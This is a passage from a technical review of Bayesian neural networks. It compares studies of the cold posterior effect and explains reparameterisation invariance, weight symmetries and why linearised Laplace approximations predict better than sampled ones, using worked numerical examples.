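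covariance = σ² exp(−distance / λ)

They used λ = 1, which gives adjacent weights a correlation of 0.37 and weights in opposite corners a correlation of 0.06. (This λ is a length in pixels, not a temperature.) They compared the priors by SG-MCMC on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with five chains per setting.

| Network and data | Heavy-tailed priors | Correlated Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Better at T = 1; effect gone or reversed | Not tried |
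| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Worse when cold; effect reduced | Slightly better; effect about the same |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Worse; effect reduced | Better, mainly when cold; effect slightly larger |

The cold posterior effect can shrink because the predictions at T = 1 improve or because the cold ones get worse, and only the improvement counts as a cure. In the fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors lowered the error and the NLL at T = 1, and temperatures above 1 brought no further gain, so the Bayesian posterior performed about as well as the posterior at any other temperature. In the small convolutional networks, all the priors performed much alike at T = 1, and the heavy-tailed ones reduced the effect by making the cold posteriors worse. In ResNet-20, the correlated prior improved the predictions, but most at low temperatures, so the effect grew.

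Fortuin and colleagues conclude that a bad prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, but that their results leave open whether some untried prior could remove it in ResNets. The ResNet evidence is also weaker because of poorer convergence, as measured by R̂, which compares the spread between independent chains with the spread within each one and should be at most about 1.01. For the loss on test images, R̂ was between 1.000 and 1.007 in the fully connected networks, but about 1.11 to 1.13 in ResNet-20 without data augmentation, so those chains had not fully converged on the same distribution. In nine small regression tasks, T = 1 was always best and no prior stood out, but R̂ was between 1.5 and 2.5, too high to support much of a conclusion.

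The method is somewhat circular, since priors modelled on the results of ordinary training favour the solutions that ordinary training finds. Fortuin and colleagues accept the comparison with empirical Bayes, which fits a prior to data, but point out that they took only the family of distributions from the trained weights, not its exact settings. The heavy-tailed priors also did not improve every measure. In the fully connected networks, they improved calibration on FashionMNIST but worsened it on MNIST.

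### Four priors under seven approximations

The main experiments of Fortuin and colleagues took about 10,000 GPU-hours, far more than most users of these small networks would use. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues asked whether the prior matters as much under approximations that need less computation. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors, the last of which has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite.

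Cheng and colleagues applied each of seven methods to MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, always cooling the whole posterior. Two of the methods were forms of mean-field variational inference, Bayes by Backprop and the newer IVON. A third was a Laplace approximation that predicts through a first-order approximation of the network. The other four trained several networks, or particles, together and added a force to keep them from all settling on the same solution. The force pushed the weights apart in two of these methods and the networks' outputs apart in the other two.

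For a given method and data set, the four priors gave nearly the same accuracy across the temperatures. For a few combinations of method and data set, the NLL differed somewhat between priors, but by less than it did between methods. The two mean-field methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect and the lowest accuracy, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had a good NLL but a poor ECE. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training and depended little on temperature, though they depended on it somewhat more when the force acted on the outputs.

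This may be because cooling the whole posterior does not move the MAP estimate, so temperature can only change how far a method spreads its weights around that estimate. Cooling improves a mean-field or Laplace approximation when it removes harmful spread. For the mean-field case, Cheng and colleagues point to a 2026 analysis in which cooling offsets overestimated predictive variance. Particles that repel one another only weakly are close to a deep ensemble of MAP estimates, so temperature has little effect on them. A small cold posterior effect therefore does not prove that a method approximates the posterior well.

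Several features of the design limit what the experiments can show about priors. Cheng and colleagues fixed each prior's settings, including its scale, so they compared only one member of each family. They ran each configuration with three random seeds. They chose learning rates and batch sizes by validation accuracy, which is less sensitive to the quality of the uncertainty than the log predictive density, and they blame this choice for spikes in the Laplace approximation's NLL and ECE curves. The Laplace approximation kept only the diagonal of the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, an estimate of the curvature of the loss, and so treated the weights as independent. None of the four priors had correlations within filters.

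### Reconciling the two studies

The studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Fortuin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with mean-field variational inference, and the choice of prior made little difference there too. A mean-field Gaussian cannot have heavy tails or correlations between weights, so it loses most of the prior's distinctive shape, although the prior can still shift each weight's mean and variance. The approximation can therefore hide a difference between two exact posteriors.

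The networks also differ. Heavy-tailed priors succeeded most clearly in fully connected networks, but Cheng and colleagues used only convolutional ones, including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. In the small convolutional networks of Fortuin and colleagues, the priors performed similarly at T = 1, even with careful sampling.

In cold convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors did worse than Gaussian ones in the sampling experiments, but Cheng and colleagues saw little difference. At very low temperatures a mean-field approximation shrinks towards a single MAP estimate, so its inability to represent the posterior's shape should hardly matter. The scale of the priors or the training procedure could explain the discrepancy, but neither study varied both the scale and the approximation method enough to show which.

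Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation first, then tuning the temperature, and choosing among simple priors last. This advice is reasonable for someone with a fixed computing budget.

### The likelihood as the culprit

Aitchison argues that the main fault in image classification lies in the likelihood. The usual likelihood treats a label as one person's judgement of what an image shows, but CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful images, and ImageNet required several labellers to agree. Suppose an image enters the data set only if S independent labellers all choose the same class. If a network gives that class probability p, they all choose it with probability p^S, which is exactly the usual likelihood tempered with λ = 1/S. The usual likelihood favours a network that gives the correct class probability 0.99 over one that gives it 0.90 by a factor of only 1.1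 per image. With ten labellers, the factor is 2.6.

This model also resolves an objection to tempered likelihoods. Raising each class probability to a power leaves numbers that no longer add up to 1. Wenzel and colleagues noted that one could assign the missing probability to an extra outcome, but rejected the idea because the model would then give probability to something that can never happen. In Aitchison's account, the extra outcome happens whenever labellers disagree and the image is discarded. With class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and two labellers, agreement has probability 0.81 + 0.01, and the missing 0.18 is the chance that they disagree. The match with real benchmarks is only approximate, because nobody has the discarded images.

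Aitchison tested the theory on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Cooling changed the log predictive density and the error by a factor of about three on the images with the most agreement, but by only about 20% on a random selection. On CIFAR-10, training with about 50 human labels per image removed most of the gain from tempering. But 50 labels also multiply the log-likelihood by about 50, so this second result could also reflect a simple need for stronger evidence. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity but argues that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels that exist.

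In a further test, Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the noise grew, the gain from tempering disappeared and then reversed. Aitchison took this as evidence that the prior does not cause the cold posterior effect, since label noise should not fix a bad weight prior. But Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common weight priors overestimate label noise. If they are right, adding noise makes the prior's assumption true, so the effect should also vanish if the prior is its cause.

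Their argument is consistent with the fact that draws from an N(0, 1) prior are often extremely confident, because those draws are confident about arbitrary labels. If the prior gives much less probability to functions that are confident about the correct label of every training image than to functions that fit the labels loosely, the posterior at T = 1 will favour the loose fits.

Adlam and colleagues show that in Gaussian process regression, a cold posterior is the exact posterior of another model. A Gaussian density raised to the power 1/T is still Gaussian, with T times the variance, so cooling to T = 0.1 is equivalent to assuming a tenth of the noise variance and a tenth of the prior variance. The cold posterior effect can therefore occur even with exact inference, if the model's noise variance is set too high. Classification has no such exact equivalence, because a softmax output has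 no separate noise parameter.

### Data augmentation

Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images. This practice, data augmentation, complicates the likelihood because the copies are neither new independent examples nor mere repetitions. Fortuin and colleagues found that the cold posterior effect in ResNet-20 almost disappeared without data augmentation. Noci and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found the same with the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Results from long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs are consistent with these findings.

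Wenzel and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this. They trained ResNet-20 without augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. Cooling then raised the accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.8% and left the NLL at about 0.39. They considered the result slightly inconclusive and relied on the film review network, which used neither technique and still benefited from cooling. Augmentation is thus sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary.

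The curation theory does not easily explain these results. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, so under that theory cooling should help with or without augmentation. Noci and colleagues tested curation directly by using a trained network to simulate several labellers and discarding every image on which the simulated labellers disagreed. Cooling then helped only if the test images had been filtered in the same way. Curation can cause the effect, but it does not seem to have done so in these two benchmarks.

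*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) combines the explanations, arguing that augmentation changes how much label noise the model assumes, curation lowers the noise actually present, and tempering corrects the mismatch. A noisy Dirichlet model, which allows beliefs about label noise to be specified explicitly, showed no cold posterior effect under augmentation. But Arbel and colleagues report that modelling the noise correctly removes only part of the effect. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Nabarro and others, in which the effect persisted under a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

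Cheng and colleagues' mean-field methods needed strong cooling on CIFAR-10 even without data augmentation. SG-MCMC with Gaussian priors needed hardly any on the same images, also without augmentation. The networks were not identical, but the contrast suggests that most of the cold posterior effect in mean-field inference comes from the approximation, so a better prior or likelihood probably would not remove it.

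### What is left for the prior

The best evidence against the Gaussian prior comes from small data sets. Noci and colleagues trained ResNet-20, with an N(0, 1) prior and no augmentation, on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 SVHN images. The full data set had shown no cold posterior effect, but the subsets did, and the effect grew stronger as they became smaller. A harmful prior can explain this, because its influence grows as the data shrink. Curation cannot explain it, because a random subset is exactly as curated as the full data set and should have the same best temperature. Shorter sampling was not the reason either, because the number of training steps was the same for every subset.

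Noci and colleagues found the same trend in an artificial problem with two round clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line. A network with one hidden layer can represent that line, so the prior did not exclude the right answer. With 32 points, the posterior at T = 1 produced a more complicated boundary than the cold posterior. This suggests that the Gaussian prior gave too much probability to complicated functions, at least in a network of that size. The result contrasts with the work on random weights that found a preference for simple functions, although a prior can favour simplicity overall and still favour it too weakly for a very simple problem. Noci and colleagues left open whether the same happens in real tasks, and they did not test whether another weight prior would remove the effect in the SVHN subsets.

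Data augmentation may also involve the prior. Flipping images during training reflects the belief that a flipped cat is still a cat, which is a belief about functions. Fortuin and colleagues cite earlier work that builds this belief into the prior by requiring the function to give the same output for both images. On that view, a prior without this property is misspecified, even if the problem first appears in the likelihood.

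The prior, the likelihood and the approximation can each cause the cold posterior effect by making the posterior underfit the training data. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect arises only when the posterior underfits. A wrong prior or likelihood may instead cause overfitting, and then cooling does not help. Because a wrong prior need not cause the effect, the size of the effect is a poor way to rank priors. The log predictive density at T = 1 is a better one, provided that the sampler is accurate enough to reveal the differences between priors.

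## What reparameterisation invariance means

Several of the experiments on priors suggested that the approximation was the larger source of error. One suspected reason is that approximate posteriors lack reparameterisation invariance, but researchers use that phrase for invariance under three different changes. The first is a change of coordinates, which describes the same weights by other numbers, such as their logarithms. The second is a symmetry, which replaces the weights with others that compute the same function for every input. The third replaces the weights with others that give the same predictions as the trained network on the training inputs but different predictions elsewhere. A method can be invariant under one of these changes and not the others, and even the exact posterior is not invariant under all three.

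### Changing the coordinates

A probability density is probability per unit of something, so its value depends on the units. Suppose a positive weight w has the density p(w) = w exp(−w). The slope of its logarithm is 1/w − 1, so the mode is at w = 1. Now describe the same weight by u = log w. An interval of small width du in u covers a width of w × du in w, so the density per unit of u has an extra factor of w:

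p(u) = w exp(−w) × w = w² exp(−w)

This extra volume factor moves the mode to w = 2. For the coordinate 1/w, the factor is w² and the mode is at w = 3. The table also gives the exact probability that w exceeds 3 and its Laplace estimate in each coordinate.

| Coordinate | Density | Mode | Exact probability of w > 3 | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w exp(−w) | w = 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
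| log w | w² exp(−w) | w = 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1/w | w³ exp(−w) | w = 3 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The exact probabilities agree because they are integrals, and the volume factor compensates for the change of units. The posterior predictive is also an integral, so it does not depend on the coordinates either. The MAP estimate does depend on them, and *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) stresses that the MAP estimate in new coordinates represents a different function. The Laplace approximation also depends on the coordinates, both because it is centred on the MAP estimate and because a distribution that is Gaussian in w is not Gaussian in log w. Roy and colleagues credit MacKay with noting in 1998 that the choice of basis matters for Laplace approximations.

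A user who changes coordinates must also convert the prior. Suppose a layer takes input from h units, and the network computes with w = v/√h while the user trains v. An N(0, 1) prior on v is the same as an N(0, 1/h) prior on w. If the user instead puts N(0, 1/h) on v, the variance of w becomes 1/h². With h = 512, the standard deviation of w drops from 0.044 to 0.002. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, make this point about two common conventions for very wide networks, which they regard as different models with different priors.

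### Carrying the metric along

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the moving mode to an unstated assumption about length. A metric is a rule that gives the length of a small step. The usual metric counts a change of one unit in any weight as length 1, so a step of du in log w has length w × du. Switching to log w and counting du itself as the length changes the metric as well as the coordinates.

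Their remedy is to write the metric as a matrix G, convert it together with the coordinates, and divide the density by √det G. In the example, G is 1 in the coordinate w and w² in the coordinate log w. Dividing the log w density, w² exp(−w), by √det G = w gives w exp(−w) again, with its mode back at w = 1. Any metric converted this way gives invariance, but researchers often use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a step changes the model's predicted probabilities.

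The same approach works for curvature. At a minimum of the loss, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of the Hessian all depend on the coordinates, but those of G⁻¹ times the Hessian do not. Kristiadi and colleagues show the effect of ignoring this dependence. They applied weight normalisation, a training technique that describes each weight vector by a length and a direction, to a trained network. The fit to the data stayed the same, but the Laplace estimate of log p(D) fell from −212.7 to −227.1. A user comparing models would have concluded that the data were almost two million times as probable under one network as under the other, although the two networks were identical.

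The remedy makes the answers consistent, but not necessarily right. A modeller who started from log w and gave it the usual metric would get the same mode, w = 2, in every coordinate. Transforming the Laplace approximation in the first row of the table along with the coordinates would give a probability of 0.02 in all of them, although the true probability is 0.20. Kristiadi and colleagues present their rules as a guardrail for other methods, and leave symmetries to future work.

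### Symmetries within one weight space

A change of coordinates relabels each setting of the weights, while a symmetry maps one setting to another in the same weight space. The table lists the most common symmetries and whether each preserves the density of the isotropic Gaussian prior.

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Change to the weights | Gaussian density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Hidden units of the same layer | Swap two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights | Same |
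| Sign flip | tanh and linear units | Reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit | Same |
| Rescaling | ReLU, leaky ReLU, maxout and linear units | Multiply the incoming weights by c > 0 and divide the outgoing ones by c | Different |
| Rotation | Linear hidden layers | Rotate the hidden units and undo the rotation in the next layer | Same |
| Overall scaling | Normalised layers | Multiply the layer's weights by c > 0 | Different |

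The Gaussian density depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which permutations, sign flips and rotations do not change. Kobialka and colleagues point out that a prior with different variances for different weights can break the permutation symmetry too.

Permutations and sign flips produce a finite but enormous number of equivalent weight settings. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, count m! orderings and 2ᵐ sign patterns for a layer of m tanh units, which gives about 10²⁵⁴ equivalent settings for nearly every function when the layer has 128 units. They also proved that these copies do not affect exact predictions if the prior has the same symmetries, so it is enough to integrate over one representative of each group of copies and multiply by the size of the group. In a network with three hidden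 layers of 16 tanh units, each function has about 10⁵⁴ copies, but the predictions had settled after 1,274 samples, one from each of 1,274 chains.

### Does the true posterior give each function one density?

Roy and colleagues criticise approximate posteriors for giving one function several densities, although the exact posterior can do the same under a Gaussian prior. Søren Hauberg, a co-author, goes further in the August 2026 DTU lecture *Bayesian deep learning*, saying that an approximate posterior with several densities for one function "violates the basic rules of probability".

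In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x), the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give x for positive inputs and zero for the rest. Their squared weights sum to 2 and 4.25, so under an N(0, I) prior the densities have the ratio

exp((4.25 − 2)/2) = exp(1.125) ≈ 3.1

More data does not change this ratio. The true posterior assigns equal density to all weights that represent the same function only if the prior does too. A wide Gaussian prior nearly does so for weight settings that are close together. With a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the density ratio between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) is only 1.01, but between (1, 1) and (20, 0.05) it is 7.3.

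Only an improper prior can meet the condition for rescaling, as Kobialka and colleagues noted. The strip between the curves w₁w₂ = 1 and w₁w₂ = 2 has infinite area, so any positive density that did not fade along the strip would give it infinite probability. Wiese and colleagues exclude ReLU networks from their main result, but suggest that one representative of each function would be enough there too. With a Gaussian prior, one is not enough, because the density at a representative depends on the scale chosen for it.

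In larger networks, a prior can have equal density at equivalent weight settings without treating them equally, because rescaling changes volumes in weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) calculates the change in volume. For a ReLU unit with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume of any small region by 2¹⁰⁰/2¹⁰ = 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. If the density were the same in both regions, the second would have about 10²⁷ times the probability of the first, although both contain the same functions.

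Hauberg's stronger charge is also mistaken, because the density is defined over the weights, not the function. Similarly, a joint distribution of people's heights and body masses can give different densities to two people with the same body mass index without breaking any rule of probability. To find how common an index is, we add up the probability of all the combinations of height and mass that produce it.

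### Adding up equivalent weights

The same sum gives functions a definite probability. For any set A of functions,

P(A | D) = ∫ p(w | D) dw, over all w whose function is in A

In the two-weight network with w₂ > 0, the slope a = w₁w₂ determines the function. Adding up the N(0, I) density along the curve for each slope, with its volume factor 1/w₂, gives

p(a) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−(t² + a²/t²)/2) dt/t, for t from 0 to infinity

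Here t stands for w₂. Numerical integration gives a prior probability of 3.7% for slopes between 1 and 2, and 1.1% for slopes between 2 and 3. Neither probability depends on the choice of coordinates or of equivalent weights. The density at a single weight setting can be misleading, because (2, 0.5), with slope 1, has a lower density than (√2, √2), with slope 2, although the total density along the curve is 3.7 times as high for slope 1.

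Sampling weights at random and looking at the resulting functions automatically sums the probability of equivalent weights, because they produce the same function. Even a crude Gaussian over the weights therefore defines a legitimate distribution over functions. The valid objection to it is that it may assign the wrong probabilities to sets of functions.

Roy and colleagues consider integrating the approximate posterior over all equivalent weights, and dismiss this as correct but impractical. It would not improve the predictions, even for a Gaussian that underfits, because averaging predictions over sampled weights already includes that integral.

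Summing the probabilities of equivalent weight settings matters when a method measures distances between distributions. *PAC--Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) studies upper bounds on a model's error on new data that grow with the KL divergence between posterior and prior. If equivalent weights count as separate hypotheses, this divergence can include differences that don't affect the function. Suppose two functions have two weight settings each, and the prior gives every setting a probability of 1/4. A posterior that puts 1/2 on one setting of each function has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the prior, yet both distributions give each function a probability of 1/2. Grouping the equivalent settings reduces the divergence to zero and leaves the average error unchanged.

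### Agreement on the training inputs only

Roy and colleagues also use "reparameterisation" for weights that give the same outputs on a chosen set of inputs, usually the training inputs. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), illustrates the difference by adding a bias to the two-weight network:

f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x) + w₃

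Suppose the only training input is x = 1/3. The weights (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −1/3) both give an output of 1/3 there. At x = 1 the first setting gives 1 and the second gives 1.67, and at x = −1 they give 0 and −0.33. All the weights that give 1/3 at the training input form a curved surface, which Miani compares to a skateboarding ramp. Moving up or down the ramp rescales w₁ and w₂ without changing the function, while moving sideways changes the output at every input except 1/3.

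A user loses nothing by treating (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0.5, 0) as one hypothesis, because they give the same function, but treating (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −1/3) as one would discard their disagreement at x = 1, which is the epistemic uncertainty that a BNN is supposed to measure. Under an N(0, I) prior, the density is 4.7 times as high at (1, 1, 0) as at (2, 1, −1/3). This preference is legitimate because the two are different functions that the data do not distinguish.

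More data shrink the set of weights that agree on the training inputs. A second training input at x = 1 fixes both the slope and the bias, so only the weights on the rescaling curve still agree. Miani writes that every finite data set leaves some weights that agree on the data and differ elsewhere. This small network is a counterexample, but the statement is a good guide for networks with many more weights than training outputs. In such networks, the null space (the directions that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order) contains both true symmetries and directions that change the function away from the data. Hauberg notes in his lecture that the curvature matrix can be used to identify the true symmetries only if it is averaged over all possible data, and that with the training set alone its null space also includes directions that change the function elsewhere.

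### Why curvature depends on the chosen weights

Dinh and colleagues were interested in why trained networks generalise. A popular explanation held that training finds flat minima, where the loss changes little when the weights do. They showed that one can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. Suppose the two-weight network has one training example, x = 1 with answer 1, and noise of variance 1. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, and at any minimum its Hessian is

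[ w₂²  1 ; 1  w₁² ]

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, for the direction along the curve of equivalent weights, and w₁² + w₂². The second is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), although all three settings compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Equivalent settings generalise equally well, so flatness in the raw weights cannot by itself explain generalisation.

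The Laplace approximation computes its covariance from the same matrix. With 100 copies of the example and an N(0, I) prior, a Laplace approximation at (1, 1) gives w₂ a standard deviation of 0.71, and one at (2, 0.5) gives it 0.25. The product w₁w₂, which is the slope whenever w₂ is positive, averages 0.50 under the first Gaussian, 0.77 under the second and 0.99 under the exact posterior. Two approximations around the same function therefore give different distributions over functions, both far from the exact posterior. A true MAP estimate would reduce this ambiguity, because the Gaussian prior favours balanced weights such as (1, 1), but in practice training may stop before the weights are balanced.

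The remedy of Kristiadi and colleagues does not help here, because (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are points in the same weight space and carrying the usual metric into new coordinates preserves the eigenvalues 2 and 4.25. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that local analysis should instead use the quotient space, in which each set of equivalent weights is a single point. In the example, the slope a can serve as the coordinate of that space, although large networks have no such convenient coordinate. In terms of a, the loss for each data point is (a − 1)²/2, and its curvature is 1 at both settings.

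### Errors of the prior and errors of the approximation

If the prior assigns the wrong total probability to a set of functions, the error is in the model. For example, if slopes between 1 and 2 should have a probability much higher than 3.7%, the prior would be wrong, and a better approximation could not correct it. The same applies if the prior wrongly ranks functions that agree on the training data.

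The unequal densities at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) also come from the prior. They are harmless in an exact average but cause errors when a method relies on the density or curvature at a single setting. The varying Laplace estimates in the table of coordinates, and the average slopes of 0.50 and 0.77, are errors from using a Gaussian approximation in one fixed set of coordinates. Exact integration would remove them without changing the prior.

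A changed prior can be mistaken for a poor approximation, and vice versa. If a user switches from w to log w but keeps the formula N(0, I), the prior has changed, so predictions can change even if the approximation is perfect. If the user converts the prior correctly and the predictions still change, the approximation caused the change.

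## Why the Laplace approximation underfits and linearisation helps

It is easiest to see how redundant weights harm predictions in the Laplace approximation, because its Gaussian has an explicit formula. Networks sampled from this Gaussian often fit the training data far worse than the trained network at its centre. In 1992, MacKay proposed fixing this by replacing the network at prediction time with its first-order approximation around the trained weights. This works well even though it adds a second approximation, and there are competing explanations of why.

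### From curvature to covariance

Let L(w) be the negative log posterior without its constant, and let α = 1/τ² be the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance:

L(w) = −log p(D | w) + (α/2) ‖w‖²

At the MAP estimate ŵ the slope of L is zero, so a second-order expansion leaves only the curvature term:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L(w)), so the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of L at ŵ.

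For a neural network, H can be split further. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the network's outputs at x with respect to its weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. By the chain rule, each training example contributes two terms to H. One is J(x)ᵀ Λ J(x), where Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. In regression Λ is one over the noise variance, and in a two-class problem it is p(1 − p). The other term multiplies the residual, the remaining error on that example, by the second derivatives of the network. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps only the first kind of term:

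GGN = Σ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ), covariance = (GGN + αI)⁻¹

The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance, but the GGN never does. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) point out in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* that the term the GGN drops from the Hessian is exactly zero if every residual is zero, which would mean a perfect fit, or if the network is linear in its weights.

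### Image and null space

Each training example adds at most as many independent directions to the GGN as the network has outputs. If a network with a million weights learns from 10,000 images in ten classes, at least 900,000 directions have zero curvature. These directions form the null space, and the remaining ones form the image of the GGN. The covariance splits in the same way:

- variance 1/(λ + α) along an image direction with eigenvalue λ
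- variance 1/α along every null direction

The data affect the variance only in the image directions. In the null space, the variance equals the prior variance, as Roy and colleagues point out. With an N(0, 1) prior, every null direction therefore has a standard deviation of 1, however small the trained weights are.

The two suspected causes interact in the Laplace approximation. The weight prior sets how far a sample moves, and the Gaussian makes it move in a straight line instead of along the curved set of weights that fit the data. A prior that is too wide can therefore do much more harm than it would under exact inference.

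### A worked example

Suppose we train the network f(x; w) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x) on one point with input 1 and target 1, using noise variance 0.01 and prior precision 1. The weights (1, 1) fit the point exactly and lie close to the MAP estimate, (0.995, 0.995). At (1, 1), the Jacobian is J = (1, 1), so every entry of the 2 × 2 GGN is 100. Its eigenvalues are 200 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1). Adding the prior precision gives Laplace posterior variances of 1/201 and 1 in these directions.

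Moving one standard deviation along the null direction gives the weights (1.71, 0.29), where the network predicts 0.5 instead of 1. This is five noise standard deviations from the target, and the likelihood is about 270,000 times lower than at (1, 1). At two standard deviations, the prediction is 0 on the side where w₂ becomes negative and −1 on the other. Under the Gaussian approximation, predictions at the training input have a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.1 under the exact posterior.

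The first-order approximation of the network is

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

At the training input, the linearised prediction equals 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1). Moving from (1, 1) to (1.71, 0.29) adds 0.71 and subtracts 0.71, so the prediction stays at 1. Under the Gaussian approximation, the linearised prediction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, almost the same as under the exact posterior.

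The GGN worsens the problem in this example but does not cause it. At the MAP estimate, the full Hessian has a curvature of 2 in the null direction instead of the GGN's 1, because its extra term reflects how the squared weights grow along the curve of equivalent settings. The variance falls to 0.5, but moving one standard deviation in that direction still changes the prediction from 0.99 to 0.74.

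The error of sampled networks grows with the number of weights. Suppose the network has 1,000 hidden units and all 2,000 weights equal 0.032, so that it again predicts 1. The GGN still has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 200, and the Laplace approximation has variance 1 in the other 1,999 directions. Networks sampled from this Gaussian have a root-mean-square error of about 24, while the linearised prediction still has a standard deviation of 0.1.

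Users often reduce the underfitting by raising the prior precision after training. In the two-weight example, a precision of 10 in the covariance formula cuts the null variance to 0.1, and a step of one standard deviation along the null direction then gives a prediction of 0.95. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, note that this tuning is crucial in practice but has no theoretical justification. Roy and colleagues needed a large precision to get usable samples on CIFAR-10, and warn that such a precision shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

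### Predicting with the linearised network

Immer and colleagues explain that linearisation works because it makes predictions with the same model used to compute the posterior. The GGN is the exact curvature of the linearised network's loss, so computing the covariance from it already replaces the network with a linear model. Feeding samples from that model's posterior into the original network, which Roy and colleagues call sampled Laplace, mixes two models. Immer and colleagues recommend predicting with f_lin, which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Roy and colleagues call this linearised Laplace.

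Immer and colleagues compared sampled and linearised Laplace on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. They used the same Gaussian for both, with a Kronecker-factored (KFAC) covariance, which ignores correlations between layers and simplifies those within a layer. Sampled Laplace was 21.7% accurate, linearised Laplace 81.4% and the trained network alone 80.9%. Their NLLs were 2.11, 0.601 and 0.605 respectively. An older method that artificially shrinks the covariance reached 80.8% without linearisation, which also suggests that the sampled weights were too far from the trained ones. Linearised Laplace was better than the trained network at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.843 against 0.792.

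Part of this recovery is almost automatic. The linearised outputs follow a Gaussian centred on the trained network's outputs, so averaging over them seldom changes the predicted class. Accuracy close to that of the trained network is therefore weak evidence of a good posterior, and NLL and AUROC are more informative.

Sampled Laplace can underfit even when a network has few weights, although Roy and colleagues say that it does so only when the network has more weights than the data can determine. Immer and colleagues give a counterexample with two weights, using the function 5 tanh(wx + b) and labels that switch from 0 to 1 as x increases. The exact posterior allows only positive slopes w, but the symmetric Gaussian also covers negative ones, for which the predicted probability of label 1 falls as x increases. Bergamin and colleagues also obtained poor functions from sampled Laplace with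 a network of 15 hidden units (46 weights) and 150 training points. The null space is the extreme case of a more general problem. Wherever the data constrain the weights weakly, the Gaussian is wide, and its samples can lie so far from the mode that the network behaves very differently.

### Weights at zero distance

Roy and colleagues explain the benefit of linearisation through redundancy in the weights. In a linear model, the null-space part of a weight sample does not affect the training predictions, but in the real network it does, and the resulting change appears as uncertainty in sampled Laplace.

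To extend the idea to nonlinear networks, they call two weight settings equivalent if a continuous path connects them along which no training prediction changes, and treat each class of equivalent settings as one point of a quotient space. They measure the length of a small step ε by how much it changes the training predictions, which for noise variance 1 gives

distance² = Σ ‖f(xₙ; w + ε) − f(xₙ; w)‖² ≈ εᵀ GGN ε

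From the weights (1, 1), the step (0.01, 0.01) changes the prediction by 0.0201 and has a length of about 0.02 under the GGN. The step (0.01, −0.01) changes the prediction by only 0.0001 and has a length of zero. The GGN is therefore a pseudo-metric, because a metric would give every nonzero step a positive length. Roy and colleagues proved that two weight settings are at distance zero exactly when they are equivalent, so an algorithm can respect the equivalence classes without listing their members.

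Their sampler, a diffusion, starts at ŵ and takes many small random steps:

w ← w + √h G(w)^(−1/2) ε

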